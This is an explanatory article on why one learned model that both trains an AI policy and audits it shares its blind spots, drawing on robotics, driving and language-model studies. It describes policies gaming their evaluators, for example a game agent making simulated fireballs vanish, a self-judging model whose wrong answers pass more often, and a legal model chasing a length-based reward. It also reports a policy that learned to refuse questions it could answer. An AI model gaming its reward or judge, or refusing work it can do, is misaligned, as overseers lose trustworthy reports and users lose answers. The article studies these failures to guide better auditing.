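# Shared blind spots when one learned model both trains a policy and audits it

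## How one learned model comes to train a policy and then judge it

Developers of robots, self-driving cars and language models often train an AI system against a learned model's predictions or scores, then use the same model to check whether the system is good enough, or safe enough, to release. Training tends to remove the faults that the model can detect, but a fault it cannot detect, called a *shared blind spot*, may survive training and then pass the check as well.

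The *policy* is the system being trained, which chooses the actions or writes the answers. A robot's policy turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put carrot on plate", into arm movements. A chatbot's policy turns a prompt into text. A *world model* is a learned simulator. Given the recent past and a proposed action, it predicts a likely future, sometimes as video and sometimes as a compact string of numbers that no person could read. A *learned judge* scores a policy's output. It may be a reward model, which is a network trained only to give scores, or a general-purpose language model with a marking scheme in its prompt.

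*Trainer* and *auditor* are roles. The trainer is the model whose predictions or scores shape the policy. The auditor is whatever is used to decide whether the trained policy is safe or good enough, before or during use. It can be a world model, a learned judge, a human inspector or a week of testing on a track.

### One robot policy, from logged data to a success rate

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a learned simulator, WorldGym, both to train a policy for a small tabletop robot arm and to judge it. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) built WorldGym only to audit policies, as described in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*. They trained it on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of recordings from many kinds of robot. Given some video frames and the arm's next commands, WorldGym generates the frames that should follow.

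The policy already had some skill from imitating human demonstrations. To improve it, Sharma and colleagues gave the simulator, WorldGym, a single photograph of a scene and gave the policy an instruction. The policy chose a movement, WorldGym generated the resulting frames, and the policy responded to those frames, repeating the cycle for up to 40 steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that reads both images and text, then received a sample of the frames and returned 1 for success or 0 for failure. Its prompt warned that the video came from a prediction model and might contain artifacts. The warning is fair, but it could also make the judge lenient towards the simulator's errors.

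The policy made eight such attempts at a task, and the training rule compared them with one another. Each attempt *k* received an "advantage"

A(k) = (r(k) − μ) / (σ + ε),

where r(k) is the verdict on that attempt, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight verdicts, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three attempts out of eight succeed. Then μ is 0.375 and σ about 0.52, so each success gets roughly +1.2 and each failure roughly −0.7. The update makes the movements in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight verdicts agree there is nothing to compare, and the method discards the group. No robot moves during any of this.

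The team then audited the new policy by running it in WorldGym again, to estimate its real performance and to "ensure policy is safe for testing". The audit used new opening photographs but the same list of tasks and the same simulator. A vision-language model judged each attempt five times, and the majority verdict decided the result. In Quevedo and colleagues' version of this protocol, that model is also GPT-4o. The reported failure rate fell from 42% for the original policy to 26% for the retrained one.

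Let V(T, R) be the average verdict when dynamics T determine what happens in a trial and judge R labels it a success or failure. A robot's owner cares about V with the real world as T and the true outcome as R. Training raises V(T̂, R̂), where T̂ is the learned simulator and R̂ is the learned judge. The audit then measures V(T̂, R̂) again on new photographs. These will expose a policy that has only memorised a few scenes, but they are much less likely to expose one that relies on an error in T̂ or R̂, because the same error is present in both training and the audit.

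After the simulated audit, Sharma and colleagues ran physical trials. In one task, putting a toy eggplant into a sink, success rose from 4% to 72%. The four tasks in these trials were not among those used to calculate the 74% figure, so that figure has no direct counterpart on a real robot. The researchers also warn that policies trained this way may exploit "hallucinated physics", and they call for rigorous safety checks before any safety-critical use.

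### The same loop in a language model

The loop is shorter for a language model because its answer is itself the outcome, so nothing has to be simulated. A developer collects comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers, and trains a reward model to predict their choices. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The training rule in World-Gymnast came to robotics from language models. Some developers skip the human comparisons and have a general-purpose language model score the answers against a written rubric.

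The developer tests whether the new policy is better or safer than the old one by giving it unseen prompts and having a model grade the answers. The grader may be the same judge that supplied the rewards, or a close relative, such as a later version or another model that started from the same base and learned from much the same text. If the judge tends to treat confident-sounding answers as correct, training rewards the policy for sounding confident, and the grader then marks those answers higher, so the policy's score rises whether or not its answers have improved.

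GPT-4o's role in World-Gymnast is a small example of this in robotics. A robotics developer can therefore have two components to worry about that are shared between training and evaluation, the simulator and the judge.

### Ranking, certifying and monitoring

Auditors do three rather different jobs, and an error that is harmless in one can be serious in another.

The least demanding use is to rank candidate policies. A training run saves many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and somebody has to choose among them. 1X, a company that makes humanoid robots for the home, uses its world model for this. 1X estimates that a world model that judges individual attempts correctly only 70% of the time can still pick the better of two policies 90% of the time, if their true success rates are 15 points apart. Suppose the model misjudges 30% of successes and 30% of failures. A policy that succeeds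 half the time will then score 50%, and one that succeeds 65% of the time will score 56%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 6, but with enough attempts the better policy still scores measurably higher. Quevedo and colleagues found a similar result with WorldGym, which overrated unfamiliar actions yet kept policies in the right order.

The arithmetic depends on the errors affecting both policies equally. There is little reason to expect that when only one of them was trained inside the model.

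To *certify* a policy is to decide that it may be released. That decision depends on the policy's absolute score, not just its rank among the candidates. In the example above, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time would score 68%, so a reader could not tell from the score how often the robot fails. Scores that are too high are worse than scores that are too low, because they can put a dangerous policy into use. The simulated check before World-Gymnast's physical trials was a modest certification that the policy was fit to run on a real arm. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), regulators may eventually use simulated driving tests to decide whether automated vehicles are safe to deploy. Raquel Urtasun, who founded the self-driving company Waabi, told Axios that proof of the simulator's realism should come first.

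*Monitoring* a policy means checking its actions while it is in use. This is usually done with a safety filter, which examines each action the policy proposes and replaces risky ones with something safer. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has one on board its cars. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI-based layer that checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and that acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. A monitor needs to judge only the current situation, which is easier than predicting performance across a whole city, but it has a fraction of a second to do so, and nobody reviews its decision before the car moves.

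### Why developers combine the roles

One learned model comes to both train and judge a policy mostly because real trials are slow. 1X says that fully evaluating one humanoid policy across a range of homes takes days to weeks. Each checkpoint needs hundreds to thousands of attempts to produce meaningful statistics, and one round of training can produce dozens of checkpoints. AutoEval, the automated real-robot test station that Sharma and colleagues used, runs about 850 attempts a day by 1X's account, so testing 30 checkpoints at 1,000 attempts each would take about five weeks. AutoEval also handles only fixed tabletop scenes.

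Real trials also take up operators' time and wear out hardware, and a half-trained policy fails often, sometimes near people. With cars, the events that matter most hardly ever happen. Waymo (2026) lists a tornado, a wrong-way truck and an elephant among the scenes its simulator can generate. No developer could stage enough of these on a public road, and trying would be dangerous.

Developers have a practical reason to use the same model as both trainer and auditor: a good simulator needs a great deal of data, and both jobs need much the same data. 1X found that recordings of its own policies at work, especially of their failures, did the most to make its world model's evaluations accurate. Without them, the model's predictions became more optimistic, with objects shifting into positions that were easier for the robot to handle. A developer who has collected those failures will naturally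 put them all into one model, because splitting them between two would probably make both worse.

Quevedo and colleagues also point out that there are many tasks and policies but only one physical world, with one set of laws, so a single world model could in principle evaluate any policy on any task. A second model would be redundant if both were perfect, because they would agree about everything. Since simulators do make mistakes, a second one can be worth having, but only if its mistakes differ from those of the first.

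### Systems that combine the roles today

The clearest robotic example is the simulator that *Genie Envisioner* (2025) presented from the start as support for both training and evaluation. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) adds a learned judge that marks each generated frame as success or not-yet-success. The developers use the judge's output as an "automated referee" when they evaluate a policy and as a reward signal when they improve one. So far their method of improvement has been simple. They ran a policy in the simulator and added the attempts that the judge scored highly to the policy's training examples. On three tasks with a real robot, average success rose from 42% to 57%.

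The simulator and the judge are currently separate networks, trained separately. The developers hope to merge them into one model that produces both the future frames and an evaluation of them in a single pass. They see an advantage in letting the reward draw on everything the world model has learned, though it would presumably draw on the world model's mistakes too.

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's much larger system, in which a Driver (the policy), a Simulator (the world model) and a Critic (the learned judge) are all adapted from a single Waymo Foundation Model. The Simulator and the Critic train the Driver by reward and penalty. The Critic also flags poor driving in logs from the road, and Waymo turns those cases into better examples for the Driver to learn from. The same two components then audit the Driver, with the Simulator testing the corrected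 behaviour and the Critic verifying the fix.

A wider safety framework, which includes expert human judgment, decides on release, and the onboard layer checks every path after that. It is hard to tell how independent that layer is, because Waymo calls it separate but also lists signals for validating the car's paths among the foundation model's outputs. The Simulator may have become a little less closely related to the Driver. Since February 2026, Waymo has described its simulated environments as the product of a model built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo writes in its 2026 list of lessons that without a good Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework", but a Critic derived from the same model as the Driver may not remove that risk.

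1X (2025) lists optimising policies as one purpose of its world model and calls the model a "unified path" to both training data and evaluation, but its published experiments use the model to judge policies, not to train them. 1X (2026) introduced a world model with the same name, though not necessarily the same weights, that acts as the policy. It generates a video of the robot doing the task, and a second network converts the video into movements. The company says it plans a cycle in which the robot's own experience drives exploration, evaluation and refinement.

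### What the four views disagree about

Nobody in this literature seems to consider the arrangement safe as it stands. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), concludes that a model which trains a policy "cannot by itself certify it", because the policy has adapted to the errors that the audit is supposed to find. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), says the value of a simulated evaluation depends on whether the evaluator is "sufficiently independent" of the system under test.

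People disagree about what must differ between the trainer and the auditor before the auditor's approval counts as evidence. One view is that developers must build the auditor separately, so that its errors fall in different places. Another is that a single model can do both jobs if it is cautious wherever it is unsure. A third is that an auditor must know what the policy knows, or it will miss things even if it was built separately. The last is that no model's verdict counts as evidence until somebody has checked it against measured real-world outcomes.

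## Why training leaves the faults that the same model cannot detect

Suppose the policy of an untrained delivery robot would do something dangerous in 100 situations. The model used to train it can recognise the danger in 90 of them, and training penalises the dangerous behaviour in those 90 until it stops. If the developer then uses the same model to audit the policy, the audit will report no hazards, because the 10 that remain are the ones the model cannot recognise.

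A separately built auditor can do better without being more accurate overall. Suppose it also misses 10 of the original 100 hazards, but its misses are independent of the trainer's. It then has a 90% chance of catching each of the 10 remaining hazards, so it finds 9 of them on average. Separately built models may still share some blind spots. If 5 of the new auditor's 10 misses are among the remaining hazards, it finds only the other 5.

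| Auditor | Misses among the original 100 | Finds among the 10 left | Still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer itself | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Separate model, half its misses shared | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Separate model, unrelated misses | 10 | 9 on average | 1 on average |

In a test on the untrained policy, all three auditors would have caught 90% of the hazards, and a developer could not have told them apart. The figure that matters after training is the miss rate on the failures that are left:

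P(undetected failure) = P(failure) × P(miss | failure),

where P(miss | failure) is the chance that the auditor passes a case in which the policy fails. Training cuts P(failure), here from 100 hazards to 10. When the trainer is also the auditor, training raises P(miss | failure) from 10% to 100%. The policy had 10 undetectable hazards before training and has the same 10 afterwards. The robot really is safer than it was, but the audit no longer carries any information about the danger that remains.

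Training can add hazards as well as remove them, because an error in the model can make a bad action look good. The example assumes that training only removes them, so it is optimistic. *Model exploitation* is when a policy scores well by relying on the learned model's errors. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives a simple case, in which a world model of a maze wrongly treats one wall as passable. A route through that wall reaches the goal in 3 steps, while the legitimate route takes 7. Training inside the model favours the shorter route because it scores higher, without any intent on the policy's part.

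Training steers a policy towards some of the model's errors and away from others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from recorded data, describes how optimisation pushes a policy towards unfamiliar states and actions where the model wrongly predicts a good outcome. The policy avoids states and actions where the model wrongly predicts a bad outcome. So a world model whose errors cancel out on average can still overestimate how well a policy trained inside it will perform.

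Some robot simulators overestimate success on average even before a policy is trained in them. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested world models on 240 action sequences from four robot policies across three two-armed tasks, using a conventional physics simulator to determine the true outcomes. For the baseline models, predicted success was roughly 0.919 times true success plus 0.087, so a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The overestimate was clearest for weak policies, where the models generated video of a completed grasp after the robot had missed. Training a policy in such a model would reward it for some of these misses.

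### An early demonstration in a video game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of Take Cover, a game from a research version of the shooter Doom, and then tested it in the game itself. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 attempts counts as solving the game.

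Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 attempts by a player that moved at random. They trained a world model on these recordings to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player would die. The policy had only 1,088 parameters.

In early runs, the policy found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing in some attempts. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither works in the real game. Unlike a human player, the policy received the world model's internal memory as an input, so it could learn which movements pushed that memory into a state that produced no fireballs.

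The researchers trained a policy at each of five settings of the model's temperature, which controls how random its predictions are. At a low temperature, the model almost always generates the next outcome to which it assigns the highest probability.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
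| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | none given | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 inside the model but did no better than random play in the real game. A developer who audited the policy in the same model used to train it would have seen only the high score.

That row differs slightly from the vanishing fireballs. At a temperature of 0.10 the simulated monsters do not fire, whatever the policy does, because a new fireball is never the most likely next event. The simulation therefore lacks the game's only hazard, and almost any policy would score well in it without having to learn a trick. The policy that extinguished fireballs is the better example of exploitation, since it had to learn particular movements that worked only because the model was wrong.

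More randomness made such tricks unreliable, and the policy trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the real game than in the model. At 1.30 the simulated game was too hard to learn from properly. Scores inside the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the policies in the real game to find that 1.15 was the best choice.

### Why an imperfect model must misrank some policies

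The usual definition of exploitation concerns the size of the overrating. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), a policy's real return can fall short of its predicted return by up to some amount, which grows with the model's worst error in the region where the policy uses it and with the number of steps predicted. But a model that overrated every policy by the same amount would still choose the right one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation by rankings. Write J(π, T) for the total reward that policy π can expect when dynamics T decide what happens. The real dynamics T and the learned dynamics T̂ are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

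J(π, T) > J(π′, T) and J(π′, T̂) > J(π, T̂).

In reality π is better, and in the model π′ is better.

The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the available policies can vary continuously, unless the model ranks every pair correctly or, trivially, all policies are worth the same. An example with two adjustments shows why. Suppose a robot can raise its chance of gripping firmly or its chance of approaching slowly. One point of firm grip is worth 2 in reality and 1 in the model, while one point of slow approach is worth 1 in reality and 2 in the model. Each adjustment is an improvement both in reality and in the model. But if the policy trades one point of firm grip for one point of slow approach, its value rises by 1 in the model and falls by 1 in reality.

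Wherever the direction of steepest improvement under the model differs from the true one, some change to the policy raises its value under the model but lowers its true value. Avoiding such reversals requires the two directions to match throughout the set of policies. Because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, a match over even a small region extends to all policies. The model would then have to rank every policy correctly, which an imperfect model will rarely do.

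The theorem still applies if the developer considers only policies that are close to the best, or only those that nearly always choose the same action in a given situation. It does not force a reversal if the developer considers only a finite shortlist, such as the saved checkpoints from one training run, but the paper gives no general guarantee for shortlists. It also shows by counterexample that the conditions that make a harmless imperfect reward possible are not enough to make a harmless imperfect world model possible.

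Many reversals will be too small to matter. The paper therefore adds a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if both reality's preference and the model's opposite preference exceed it. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's worst one-step error, meaning the largest gap between the probability that reality gives to some set of next states and the probability that the model gives to it. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step, so the policy in effect looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.9 that is 10 steps. No reversal larger than ε can occur as long as this effective horizon is no longer than the *safe horizon*

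H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the worst-case error is 0.01 and the tolerance is 1, the maximum reward for a single step, then H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps.

Eleven steps is a short horizon for a model whose predictions are never off by more than one percentage point. With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, so making the error a hundred times smaller extends the horizon to 101 steps, only about nine times as long. If the developer instead keeps the error at 0.01 and plans 100 steps ahead, the guarantee allows reversals of almost 50, when the best possible total is 100. The bound is tight, so some pair of real and learned dynamics does produce reversals this large.

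The guarantee also depends on the model's *worst* error anywhere, but developers normally measure its average error on held-out recordings. A maze model that predicts every move correctly except one, where it predicts with certainty that a move through a wall will succeed, has δ = 1. Its safe horizon at the same tolerance is 2 steps. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained small maze models on 500 recorded moves each, the models predicted 84–88% of moves correctly, depending on maze size. The researchers say that in practice exploitation is concentrated where the training data are sparse, which is why several methods penalise a policy for entering regions where the model is uncertain.

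The theorem shows that a badly ranked pair exists somewhere among the possible policies, but not that a given training run will find a harmful reversal. Training may never go near that pair, and a model that misranks two mediocre policies may still identify an excellent one. The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, which is not true for a robot with a camera.

Some runs turn out well. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a simulated task in which a two-link pendulum must swing upright. The differences were small across three training runs, with ten test episodes for each. The paper attributes this to predicting only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which gives errors little time to build up. It adds that models of other tasks may be less accurate. The World-Gymnast policy also improved on a real robot after training in an imperfect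 simulator.

### How search turns small errors into large ones

Whether training reaches a bad reversal depends partly on how extensively it searches. The simplest search generates K candidates, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Let candidate k have true quality q(k) and score q(k) + z(k), where z(k) is the model's error. Even if the errors average zero over all candidates, the winner's average error is usually positive, because a candidate is more likely to win when the model overrates it.

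Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a ceiling on this effect. They assume that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution with variance v, or rarer. Formally, for any positive number λ, the average of exp(λz) is at most exp(λ²v/2). The exponential of the largest error cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials of all K errors, and the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. Together these give

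exp(λ · E[max z]) ≤ E[exp(λ · max z)] ≤ K · exp(λ²v/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by λ,

E[max z] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error, so on average the winner is overrated by at most √(2v log K).

Suppose a judge marks out of 100 and its errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, so that v = 25. The ceiling is about 10.7 points with 10 candidates and 21.5 with 10,000. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest averages about 7.7 points among 10 candidates and 19.3 among 10,000, which is not far below the ceiling. If the candidates differ widely in true quality, the winner may be the best one, and the overrating will be smaller.

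The calculation that a thousand times as many candidates only doubles the ceiling assumes that the errors keep the same distribution throughout the search. But each training update changes the policy that generates the next candidates, and can shift those candidates towards answers or actions that the model increasingly overrates. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to an adaptive search, provided the errors still average zero given everything the search has learned so far. They say this condition can fail when a policy trains against the judge throughout.

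If the same model then audits the winner, it returns q + z again, so the audit repeats the overrating. An auditor whose errors are unrelated to the trainer's would return q on average.

Scoring the winner again with the same model helps a little. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a learned judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise varies between gradings, so repeated gradings, like the five per attempt in World-Gymnast's audit, average some of it away. Bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, recurs in every grading, and the policy learns to satisfy it. Nobody can work out the bias from the scores alone, because a score of 80 could belong to an answer worth 80 or to one worth 60 that the judge overrates by 20. Afrin and Shihab prove the same for a panel of judges, where an error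 they all share cannot be detected from their scores.

### The same effect in learned judges

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the first careful measurement of how true quality changes as a language model trains against a learned judge. Paying people to grade answers throughout every run would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human graders and called its score the "gold" score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they trained the policy against a small reward model and tracked both that model's score and the gold score.

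The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and his co-authors plotted it against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from the original policy's. They compared two ways of optimising:

- choosing the best of n answers, where gold score = d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning, where gold score = d(α − β log d).

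The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the policy is no better than at the start. The researchers chose this curve using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The fall is worse than the search calculation suggests. If a judge's errors were well-behaved noise, unrelated to quality, the gold score would rise more slowly than the judge's score but never fall. For example, if the noise and true quality were equally variable, each extra point from the judge would bring half a point of real improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy producing answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained. If longer answers were always better within that range, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond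 the point where it helps.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger policies did not overoptimise more than smaller ones, which the researchers found counterintuitive. The main doubt about the study is that the gold standard was also a reward model, with the same general design as the models it was used to check. Gao and his co-authors accept that correlation between reward models could make their results differ from what human graders would find.

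*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. It adds that others have since seen the same rise and fall with training methods that use no separate reward model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that policies exploit weaker judges faster than stronger ones from the same family.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used judges built from a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to train policies, and a model of about 120 billion parameters as the gold standard. Every policy eventually earned very high marks from the judge that had trained it. When that judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, the policy's gold score fell very low. When the judge reasoned first, the gold score peaked higher and fell less sharply, but it still fell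 eventually.

In these studies, one model trains the policy and a different one detects the resulting faults. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used one small language model, Qwen3-4B, as both policy and judge. The model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on those judgments. Zhou checked the answers against a key that the judge never received. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

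As in the hazard example, the share of undetected failures is P(failure) times P(miss | failure). P(failure) barely changed, from 79% to 80%, but P(miss | failure), the judge's chance of passing a wrong answer, rose from about 65% to 91%. Undetected wrong answers therefore grew from roughly 51% of all answers to 72%. When Zhou gave the trained policy's wrong answers to a frozen copy of the original judge, it also passed far more of them than before, so the judge becoming more lenient with training cannot fully explain the rise. The inflation did not appear when Zhou took the reward from the answer key instead of the judge and changed nothing else in the method.

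Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without showing its working. When the model could show its working, its accuracy was about 84% and the judge overstated it by only 9 points. On a test of factual questions, where the model was 89% accurate, the judge did not overstate its accuracy at all. A judge can wrongly pass only wrong answers, so a shared blind spot does the most damage where the policy still fails often.

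The effect does not require a learned judge. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a hand-written reward. The reward added up the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the answer's length, and ignored whether the answer was right. It rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7%.

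That collapse is less dramatic than it looks, because the model had mostly stopped giving an answer. The share of responses with a proper "yes" or "no" line fell from 90% to 11%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes, and the reward favored responses longer than the limit allowed. The instructions put the answer last, so the limit may have cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet tell whether this happened or the model learned not to commit to an answer. They also trained the model only once. The model was right on 66% of the questions it did answer, but it answered only about 35.

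Anyone who read a few of the responses would have noticed the missing answers. Sahoo and Shenk had designed a diagnostic score to catch this kind of failure, but they built it from the same three features as the reward, and in practice it depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could not separate right from wrong. A second check, on whether citations had a plausible form, passed every case name it found, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times and which the researchers suspect the model had memorised.

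Not every mistake by a judge becomes a fault in the policy. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using other language models as judges. When a judge rewarded an individual wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question, but only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The policy will therefore make few errors of this sort when it is audited on new questions.

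However, when the judge's errors covered a whole kind of question, they affected the policy's answers to new questions of that kind. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, then refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, although it had known all of those answers before training. It still knew most of these answers after training, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused. In another experiment, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 training answers, out of 750 questions, and this raised the refusal rate on new questions about such capitals from 5% to 90%.

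The policy's overall accuracy and overall rate of "I don't know" did not reveal the loss, because they matched those of policies trained with equally strict but random rejections. Using the judge to check the policy would have been even more misleading. An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" half a point. The strict judges accepted only 13–45% of correct answers about former states, so on these questions they would have scored a policy that always said "I don't know" above one that was always right.

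## The case for a separately built auditor

In the delivery-robot example, only the 10 hazards left after training still matter to an auditor. People who want a separately built auditor start their argument with these hazards. A check is useful only where it can fail differently from the thing it checks, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it can.

Suppose the robot's developer can choose between two auditors. The first learned from much the same data as the trainer. It misses only 5 of the original 100 hazards, but all 5 are among the 10 that survived training, so it finds only 5 of those 10. The second misses 20 of the original 100, independently of the trainer's misses, so on average it finds 8 of the 10. The second is the better choice for auditing the trained policy, even though it makes four times as many mistakes on the untrained one.

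*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a developer who combines ten safety techniques. Suppose each technique fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing. The paper concludes that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in different cases from the others, even over one that fails less often.

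Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), adds a reason to distrust the trainer in particular. When training against a judge seems to eliminate bad behaviour, the policy may have improved, or it may have learned to behave badly in ways the judge cannot detect. As a general rule, the plan recommends using different techniques for assurance (the checks that justify trusting a model) than for training. For example, a developer who plans to examine the policy's internal activations after training may be wise not to give the training judge the tools to do so.

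They say that monitoring, too, should ideally be "decorrelated" from the training techniques, because a monitor mainly serves to catch failures that training did not remove. They think it is generally fine to use the same techniques for monitoring and for checks before release, although choosing checkpoints by how rarely the monitor flags them could make the monitor slightly less effective.

Auditing with a different technique does not necessarily mean auditing with a different model. A tool that reads the policy's activations is separate from the training judge, but it is hardly separate from the policy, because it depends on the policy's own internal representations. Shah and colleagues recommend that when a company tests its defences against misuse, the red team, which tries to break those defences, should not be the team that built them, to reduce the risk of "shared blind spots".

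Wang and colleagues' survey of embodied world models says that a policy's trainer "cannot by itself certify it". The survey raises the same concern about systems that repeat the training cycle. A world model can learn from artifacts in its own synthetic data, a learned judge can reward those artifacts, and the policy can then learn to exploit them. The survey proposes running several cycles and testing against a set of physical situations and failures that the model generating the data cannot inspect. The words "by itself" allow remedies other than a second model, and a well-chosen set of hidden tests might be one.

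### What engineers mean by independence

Engineers had to decide what counts as an independent check long before anyone trained a policy in a learned simulator. They call checking a system verification and validation. Under standard 1012-2024 (IEEE, 2024), this means checking whether each product of development meets its requirements and whether the result suits its intended use. A policy can pass the first check and fail the second if the requirements are wrong. The standard covers hardware and whole systems as well as software, and what it requires depends on the system's integrity level. IEEE published this edition, the current one, in August 2025.

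NASA's independent verification and validation programme divides independence into three kinds. Technical independence means that the reviewers use their own expertise to assess the developer's processes and products. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the review and chooses which parts to examine, how and when to examine them, and which problems to pursue. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the budget. NASA's Mission Support Directorate funds the programme, but projects may also pay for services directly, which seems to weaken financial independence somewhat.

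NASA requires independent verification and validation for only some projects. Its software engineering requirement *SWE-141* covers Category 1 projects, the top tier, and Category 2 projects whose payloads fall in risk classes A or B. The head of a mission directorate can add others.

A 1993 National Academies study of Space Shuttle software called independence the most misunderstood feature of such reviews and described it as freedom to work "without interference or restraint". It also warned that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut the review just when large software changes make it more necessary. NASA reports that problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station were found well into operations, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both, and that new tools and perspectives uncover such problems. NASA is describing the value of its own programme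 here, and it gives no count of what the developers' own checks would have caught.

These definitions concern people and money much more than the sources of error. An outside laboratory with its own budget has managerial and financial independence from the company that hires it. But if it grades the company's chatbot with the same language model that supplied the chatbot's training rewards, it will miss the faults that model missed during training. A single engineer who trains two models on different data has neither kind of independence, yet the two models' errors may still overlap less.

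### What a developer can keep separate

Independence between a trainer and an auditor is therefore a matter of several separations, each aimed at a different source of error.

| What differs | Errors this can expose | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Gaps in the trainer's recordings, such as too few failed grasps | Events missing from both sets of recordings |
| Architecture | Limits of one network design, such as losing track of hidden objects | Errors that any network would learn from the same data |
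| Starting weights | Misconceptions that a model inherits from its base model | Misconceptions common to the text or video behind both base models |
| Objective | Faults that the training score ignores or rewards | Faults that neither score measures |
| Specification | Wrong or missing requirements | Hazards that nobody thought to list |
| Staff | One team's habits and misreadings | Beliefs common to the profession |
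| Incentives | Pressure to pass the policy or shrink the check | Honest mistakes |

Making an auditor different in one respect may achieve little if the error comes from something it still shares with the system it audits or the reward used in training. Waymo's Critic has a different objective from its Driver but the same starting weights. Sahoo and Shenk's diagnostic score was separate from their training reward but used the same three features.

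A shared specification is easy to overlook, because two teams usually need one to build the same thing. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, surveyed experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Many of the faults were similar across programs, and most of those came from incomplete or ambiguous specifications. In one experiment with three versions of a reactor shutdown program, 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. Testing had removed nearly all the other faults but left most of the specification faults, much as training a policy against a model removes the hazards that model can detect.

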